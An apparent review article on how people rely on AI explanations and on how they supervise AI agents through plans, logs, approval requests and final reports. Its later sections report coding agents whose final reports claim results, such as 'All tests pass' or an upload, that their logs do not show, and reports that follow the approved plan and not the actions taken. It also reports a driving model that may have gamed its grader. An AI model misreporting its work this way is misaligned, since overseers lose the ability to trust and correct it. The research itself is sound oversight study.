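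How certain the model sounded also strongly affected people's confidence, but stated certainty can be useful information. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's estimate of whether it was right, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to improve on the model's. Across all the questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

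### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Tone can affect readers even when length stays the same. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an image and a short description of a social situation, with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label that earlier annotators had agreed on, and half did not. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and added one flaw to the rest:

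- **Omission:** they removed a step that the verdict depended on.
- **Contradiction:** they made one step conflict with another.
- **Invention:** they added a detail that was not in the image or description.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, making it hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether they saw an error in the reasoning, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the AI.

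| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The table shows that people trusted the AI more when it reached the right verdict through contradictory reasoning (3.10) than when it reached the wrong verdict through reasoning with no planted flaw (1.97). Because the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, this is better evidence that agreement causes trust than the close correlation between the two ratings (r = 0.82). The correlation alone doesn't show causation, because each person gave both ratings for the same case, one after the other.

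People were also more likely to report an error when the verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning contained no planted flaw. But they were not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. For contradictions, the gap between correct reports and false alarms was 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For omissions, the gap was 27 points when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong. Disagreeing with the verdict seems mostly to have made people more willing to call any reasoning faulty.

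Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice, and people missed about 60% of them. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out that a step is missing. This is a problem for shortened reasoning like that used in the hiring experiment, because readers see no sign that a doubt has been edited out.

People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning had a hedged tone, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, especially of omissions. But these percentages seem to include reasoning without a flaw, because all three are below the overall rate for flawed reasoning, which was about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. Separate figures for flawed and flawless reasoning in each tone would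 show whether people became worse at detecting flaws or just less willing to report them.

### Why the findings on length differ

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found another large effect when they limited an AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. The AI discussed UK policies with people who rated their views before and after. The limits reduced its effect on their views from about 14 percentage points to just under 10. The experiments on length differed in several ways:

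| Experiment | Texts compared | What people gave first | Outcome | Effect of longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One argument or three | Their own decision | Agreement with the AI | No significant difference |
| Steyvers and colleagues | 24–34 words or 64–115 | Nothing | Confidence in the AI's answer | Higher confidence |
| Costello and colleagues | 588 words or 1,226 per conversation | A rating of their belief | Change in belief | No detectable difference |
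| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 50 words or 300 per message | A rating of their view | Change in view | Larger change, but speed also differed |

One possible explanation is that length matters when it adds new information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an analysis of 91,000 conversations, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Halving the words in the conspiracy conversations removed only about a third of the claims, and the message length limits in the policy discussions were much stricter. In the hiring experiment, the two extra arguments used ratings and past decisions that people could already see.

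A long explanation may also sway people less when they have their own answer to compare it with. The hiring managers had one, but the people judging exam and trivia answers did not have to give their own first, and most lacked the expertise to do so. This can't be the only reason, since people in the policy discussions had also recorded their views beforehand.

Whether a study detects an effect also depends on what it measures. Suppose someone accepts an answer whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a longer explanation raises their estimate from 60% to 75%, they become more confident but still accept the answer. Steyvers and colleagues would have detected this change, but the hiring experiment would have missed it because it recorded only whether people agreed.

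In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, answer again after seeing the AI's answer, and answer once more after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

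In an experiment where explanations did not significantly change reliance or trust, some clinicians became more confident after an explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* suggests that part of this rise may have come from answering the same question a third time.

### Should assistants hide their reasoning?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that step-by-step reasoning makes an AI look like a mind that has thought about the problem. If people also believe it knows more than they do, they may defer to it. That could explain why a single paragraph was enough to increase agreement in the hiring experiment. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons, but they did not test this experimentally.

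Other experiments suggest that such a general rule is too broad. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw step-by-step AI explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation.

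The table shows how often they followed the AI when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong:

| What the radiologists saw | Average length | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 189 words | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 209 words | 80.0% |

The two longer formats were similar in length but had very different results, so length alone can't explain how much people relied on the AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI also made different mistakes in each format.

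Cohen and colleagues found a similar benefit when 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. People also corrected more of the AI's wrong answers, 47.5% compared with 27.5% without an explanation.

The effect of showing more reasoning may depend on whether people can use it to check the answer. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, and someone answering a logic question can compare each step with the text. In the hiring experiment, people checking a recommendation had to consider personality fit, which the AI's reasoning could not cover.

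## What helps users reject an assistant's wrong answers?

An explanation can help people reject wrong answers only if it differs in some way when the answer is wrong. The robot scout's sensor reports did differ, because its camera and microphone disagreed when it missed a gunman. An assistant's reasoning often sounds much the same whether its answer is right or wrong. In experiments, people rejected more wrong answers when they could consult real sources, when an explanation contradicted itself, and when they had learned that the assistant's earlier answers were wrong. Showing arguments against an answer beside the arguments for it may also help, but the evidence for this is weaker.

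### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod and colleagues studied people who had little chance of checking an answer for themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. These people knew the basics of each subject but had not studied it to the level of the exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

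- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Trace:** the model's full reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words.
- **One-sided justification:** a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, in up to 250 words.
- **Arguments for and against:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be right, and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

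*false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted*

Someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. The figure can fall without any change in how many wrong answers people accept, because accepting more right answers also lowers it. The table therefore gives the acceptance rates as well:

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
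|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

### Did the explanations create false trust?

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace (54.0%) as with no explanation (54.2%), and slightly less often with a summary. Only the one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 percentage points. False trust was highest with the answer alone, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer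 alone.

The researchers also write that, compared with showing the answer alone, only arguments for and against helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. However, people also did both with the summary, although the improvements were smaller.

All these differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so its standard error is about 5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two rates is about 7. A difference would normally have to reach about 14 points to be significant. The largest gap in acceptance of wrong answers, between the one-sided justification and the arguments for and against, is 11 points. Acceptance of right answers was 14.6 points higher with a trace, just above that threshold. Each person also gave several of the judgments, which may make the true uncertainty larger.

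The significance tests in the paper's appendix all compare the arguments for and against with another condition. None compares traces or one-sided justifications with the answer alone, so no significance test supports the claim about false trust. Two of the tests of people's judgments were significant. People who read arguments for and against judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read a one-sided justification (p = 0.017).

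Those two results are among 12 comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.004. They also depend on statistical models that adjust for differences between people and problems. When the researchers compared the percentages directly, the advantage over the answer alone was 7.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better. An experiment would need more than 700 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, about seven times as many as this one had, to reliably detect a 7-point drop in how often people accept wrong answers.

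### What an argument against an answer can contain

The paper includes an example of arguments for and against a correct answer to a calculus problem. The argument against it is that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get −1 instead of 1 in a later step, but it identifies no actual mistake. A reader has to distinguish this kind of hypothetical doubt from a real error, which is hard without knowing the subject. Contrastive explanations of a robot's actions don't have this problem because they don't address whether the choice was right.

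The best format also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In this experiment, half of the answers were wrong, and people judged almost the same share of answers correctly with traces as with two-sided arguments. However, they accepted more of the right answers with traces. If those acceptance rates held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments would make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

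### How prior knowledge changed the results

Before seeing the AI's answer, people said whether they could solve the problem. Their share of correct judgments varied with what they said:

| Condition | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
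| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did as well without an explanation as with one. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, which they had to write down first. The results therefore don't show how much it helped to know the subject and how much it helped to commit to an answer.

People who did not know the answer did worst when they saw only the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues say that arguments for and against the answer helped these people most. The arguments did help most among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, but people who could not solve it did slightly better with a trace than with the arguments.

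These comparisons are even less certain than the overall ones. The paper doesn't give the number of judgments in each group, but 61.5% and 76.9% would fit 8 and 10 out of 13. That would be too few judgments to conclude that traces or counterarguments confuse people who know the answer.

### Why the most "helpful" explanations were not the most useful

After each judgment, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided justifications, 72.4% of arguments for and against, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. But a different model had written the one-sided justifications without seeing the reasoning, so they could not really have helped people understand it. People also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw one-sided justifications.

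People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Yet they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. A confusing trace may sometimes be a sign that the model had difficulty with the question. Another possible explanation, given the order of the questions, is that people first decided an answer was wrong and then called its trace unhelpful.

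When people saw arguments for and against an answer, they judged more accurately if they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than if they did not (50.9%). The gap was similar but smaller for one-sided justifications. High helpfulness ratings can therefore accompany better or worse judgment, depending on the format, and designers can't use them to choose between formats.

### Sources and contradictions

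An assistant can also give people sources to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9. Encouraging people to ask follow-up questions changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Across the whole study, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked a source in 7 of those cases.

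The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half of the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly.

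| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the assistant, Theta, gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the chosen questions had wrong answers that sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, people accepted more wrong answers than when it gave sources alone.

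Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71.4% of people wrote one if they had seen no explanation, compared with 28.2% of those who had. The figures for wrong answers were similar, at 65.3% and 27.6%. A follow-up question could expose a mistake, so people who are satisfied with an explanation may miss a chance to find it.

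Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the assistant's answer was wrong, even people who clicked got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not click and 19.5% for people who had no links. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but assistants sometimes cite sources that do not support their claims. An unopened link can still make an answer look well supported. People were more confident in their final answer when a wrong answer came with sources (5.43 out of 7) than when it came with nothing (4.92).

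Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

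### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability*, a paper by Fok and Weld that Palod and colleagues cite, argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. They add that many tasks are hard to verify whatever the explanation contains.

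This account fits many of the results. The population figures in Theta's answer let a reader test its claim directly, and a source lets a reader compare the answer with something the assistant did not write. The radiologists could check the AI's steps against a scan, but the hiring managers could not use the AI's reasoning to check a recommendation that ignored personality fit. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants could hardly verify, which may be why no format helped much.

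For a calculation, an assistant could give a quick test of the result, such as putting the solution back into the equation, instead of retelling how it found the solution. For a factual claim, it could quote the sentence in the source that settles the question, so that the user doesn't have to search a whole page. These suggestions follow from the argument, but the experiments described here did not test them.

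### Lower trust without more editing

Making evidence easy to inspect may not be enough if checking it still takes a lot of work. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an assistant's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in research papers. The interface marks claims that the papers do not support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. The researchers compared it with an ordinary interface in which clicking on a sentence shows its source passage.

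Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used both interfaces to improve texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars missions. One text compared four papers, and the other defended a paper against possible criticism. The team measured reliance by how little of the text people changed:

*reliance = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)*

Average trust in the language model was significantly lower with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22; p = 0.015). Reliance was nearly the same, at 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means that someone left the text unchanged apart from trivial edits. People's confidence in their edited text also hardly differed.

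Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that people became more cautious but kept the text because rewriting it was tiring and they had little time (the guidance was about 20 minutes per task). That is plausible, but the reliance score can't confirm it, because it counts corrections and style changes equally and doesn't measure how many of the model's mistakes stayed in the text. Someone who checked every claim and found them all supported would be right to change nothing. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in editing.

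### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learn from experience which assistants to doubt, but only if someone tells them the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned to it. For the first four questions, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

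The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
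| One the person had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

When people learned the right answers, they relied significantly less on an adviser that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser's record did not significantly affect how much they relied on it. Even with feedback, 61% of people who were unsure of their own answer followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, so here too, low trust did not stop people from relying on the system.

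Feedback did not help people recognise which answer was wrong. In the last two rows of the table, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, and people began 95% confident in the right answer. After four correct answers and feedback confirming them, the adviser persuaded 67% of people to abandon the right answer, compared with 38% when they had received no feedback. A good record made people more likely to accept the first mistake. Users who have learned how often a system is right still need a way to judge each answer.

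The same experiment shows how much the adviser's arguments contributed. Some people saw only a message that named the adviser's answer without giving reasons. On the fifth question, where that answer was always wrong, 17% switched after the bare message and 42% after a conversation. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a little over a minute on average.

People resisted wrong answers somewhat better when they were sure of the right one. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that AI advisers were about as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones when people were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive for right answers when people were 90% confident. The analysis was exploratory, and confidence is an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

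People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly beforehand but were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Knowledge may help most when it lets someone check a specific claim, as it did for people who already knew the answers to the exam problems.

The researchers told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so these rates don't measure how often people follow an assistant that makes an honest mistake. Unlike Palod and colleagues, they also paid nothing for correct answers, so participants had less reason to think hard.

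### When users question assistants in practice

Records of real conversations suggest that users rarely get the kind of help that worked in the experiment with Theta. Biswas and Lin looked for sources and other cues in assistants' answers that users had replied to. Of these answers, 31.9% mentioned some authority, such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A check of the automatic count suggested that it overstated mentions of authority by about half. Even after correcting for that, roughly 16 answers would mention an authority for every one that contained a web address. The records may have lost some links, and assistants that search the web may give more links now than they did in these conversations, which ended in 2025.

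Users were more likely to object or ask for evidence when an answer included a web address. The links may have helped people find problems, or users who were already doubtful may have asked for links. It isn't possible to tell which from the records.

People also questioned an assistant more during some tasks than others. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth in which users most often asked for support or objected. Users did so in at least 70% of the relevant replies in these conversations, which made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those that began with writing. One possible reason is that someone who follows technical advice, such as running a suggested command, soon finds out whether it works, whereas a draft letter has no comparable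 test.

The cues associated with doubt also varied by task. When an assistant expressed uncertainty in a technical conversation, users leaned towards asking what its answer was based on rather than proposing a correction. Users looking for information leaned slightly towards disputing an answer that came with a reasoning trace. Overall, though, traces went with more objections relative to requests for evidence in one of the two collections of conversations studied, and with fewer in the other. The collections differ in their users, their mix of models and how they preserve reasoning text, any of which could have reversed the result.

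## What do people need to be told to supervise AI agents?

Some AI agents use a language model to write code, browse the web or run errands such as booking flights. They act over many steps, as robots do, and one mistake can spoil the result. They also describe their work in fluent text, as chat assistants do, and that text may not match what they did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used such agents, and a smaller survey from April 2026 in which 59% did.

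A supervisor can see an agent's work in four main ways:

| What the supervisor sees | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan beforehand | What is the agent going to do? | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| A log of steps | What is it doing, or what did it do? | Nothing it records, but the step that matters is hard to find |
| A request for approval | Should it take this action? | Earlier mistakes that led to the action |
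| A final report | What was the result? | Steps left out, and results that nobody checked |

Developers use several of these views. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. One view can't replace another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, if a user wants the cheapest flight on Friday, the plan "search, sort by price, book" is correct even if the agent then searches for Saturday flights.

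### Approving a plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the agent succeeded on three of the tasks and on average:

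| Task | Agent's plan | No control | Edit plan | Approve steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Among people who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, although it never did. Editing the plan significantly improved results on this task but made them worse on the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. In the Japan task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, so results improved only when people approved the agent's steps.

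Neither kind of control made people significantly better at judging when to trust the agent, and having both increased their mental workload. He and colleagues counted any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake, which is too strict because the agent paid a credit card bill correctly 78% of the time when following an imperfect plan. Trusting that plan was often reasonable. The currency task is better evidence that a plausible plan can mislead people. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current agents use, so its success rates are out of date.

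### Full logs and shorter views

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, people used the ordinary display of plans, actions and screenshots. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three people noticed.

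The second study added three shorter views, with the full log still available:

| View | Content | Accuracy on wrong answers | Time spent on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | A short account linked to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 542 seconds |

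Each view came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because the steps can make sense even if the agent did one of them badly.

In the third study, people used either the full log alone or a version that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 out of 24 wrong answers with each version. When they caught one, they took an average of 230 seconds with the links and 271 without. When they missed one, they were more confident with the links (4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64). The linked version may have reassured people by putting a green tick beside any requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if it had not.

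*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 logs from web agents and found that only about three of every 12 steps mattered for checking the answer. The paper's tool picks out the pages behind an answer, reopens them with the agent's search settings and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using either this tool or ordinary source links, both of which came with the full log.

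People reached the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with the tool and 42 of 56 without it, a difference too small to show an improvement. In those cases, they were significantly faster with the tool, taking 130 seconds instead of 168. The tool is also risky because it missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered relevant.

None of these studies compared a long and a short version of the same log. The shorter views also added links, highlights or checklists. The studies therefore provide some evidence that organising a log saves time, but they don't show how long the log should be or that a shorter one helps people catch more errors.

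### Watching live and approving actions

A live display helped people predict the bottle-opening robot's next action, but they watched only short videos. Software agents can produce far more text. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped an agent's reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long to read. One felt that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

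Watching an agent can still prevent harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate people, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which left some tasks unfinished. The display also divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page.

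Requests for approval let a supervisor stop watching an agent until there is a decision to make. They work only if they arrive before the agent does something irreversible and the supervisor has enough information to judge whether to refuse. Asking about every action creates too much work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that this approach is already under strain. The paper describes a graduated system in OpenAI's web agent, Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

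In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of supervising agents. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), the choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. A well-timed request may therefore lead a person to a problematic action without helping them see what is wrong with it.

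### When all the checks pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment described the problem. In the last two, it had a fault that the checks did not detect. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

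People readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a hidden fault in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code rather than checking it.

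A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a comparison involving only 18 people, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. People also fixed more hidden faults in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%). By then they had seen how their earlier solutions had really performed, although practice could also explain the improvement.

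A message that all checks passed therefore needs to list what the checks covered. For a billing program, "refunds not tested" would show the supervisor where to look. The experiment did not test such a message.

### What final reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from real developers. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Many of the missing actions may also be irrelevant to checking the result, just as most of the steps in the web agents' logs were.

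Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. One report contained the claim "All tests pass", but the log showed only searches through test files. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. The researchers could not tell how common such claims are, because their own judgements often differed from those of the language model they used to check the claims.

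When the agent's actions differed from its original plan, the reports also tended to follow the plan more closely than the actions. This could mislead a supervisor who has approved the plan, because a report that matches the plan seems to confirm that the agent followed it. The study did not test readers, so it doesn't show how often supervisors would be misled.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claimed result to the action that verified it, and marking results that no action verified. For example, "All tests pass" would link to the test run. A short report like this could be more useful than a longer account of the work, but no experiment has compared the two yet.

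### Does a robot act on the reasoning it writes?

A vision-language-action model controls a robot or car by turning camera images and instructions into movements. Some of these models write their reasoning first, which could give a supervisor a readable explanation. As with a chat model's reasoning trace, however, the text may not match what caused the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out a test for driving models that write in stages:

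*camera image → description of the scene → justification → decision → path*

Suppose the model writes "keep lane" and plans a path straight ahead. The test replaces this decision with "turn right" but leaves the image unchanged. If the path now turns right, the written decision affects the action. If the car still goes straight, the model is producing its path alongside the text. In the strict version, the image may influence the path only through the written reasoning:

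*P(path | image, all the reasoning) = P(path | decision)*

Taken literally, this is too strict, because "turn right" doesn't specify how sharply to turn. A car needs the image to determine that, even if the written decision really controls which way it turns.

Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical for training. Instead, they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether neighbouring stages agree and whether the path fits the justification, then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On German roads, all the driving model's stages agreed in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its path error was about 4% larger than that model's. Both the training labels and the final scores came from Google's Gemini, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

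A mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its action is a useful warning. When the researchers added a falling cyclist to a scene, one model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Even when the reasoning and action agree, the reasoning may not have caused the action, since a model could choose a path and then write a justification to match.

The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of the 66 scenes with added hazards, compared with 4.6% for the best alternative. That is about five scenes versus three, too few to show that the training helped with rare dangers. A passenger could not rely on either model's text to know whether the car was about to brake.

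### Checking answers against a game agent's behaviour

Researchers can more easily change the situation and run the agent again in a game. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and fight monsters. They trained one agent to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions of four kinds, including why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword and whether it would change its plan if it knew where a diamond was.

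A separate language model answers each question. The benchmark scores the answer in three steps:

1. Another language model reads the answer and derives five predictions, each consisting of a change to the game and the action the agent should then take.
2. A program makes each change and runs the agent.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match the agent's action.

For example, if the answer is that the agent made the pickaxe because iron was nearby, the program can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes one.

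The best existing method scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues raised this to 0.46 by testing the claims in each draft answer on the agent and removing or rewriting those that failed. When the language model was asked to reflect on its draft without these tests, its answers scored 0.18. Answers from both methods scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so a supervisor could not have recognised the more accurate ones by how well they read.

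A score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. Each answer is tested on the predictions drawn from it, so an answer that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier ones. The reader was a language model, and people might draw different predictions from the same answer. The benchmark also does not measure whether people would catch more of the agent's mistakes.
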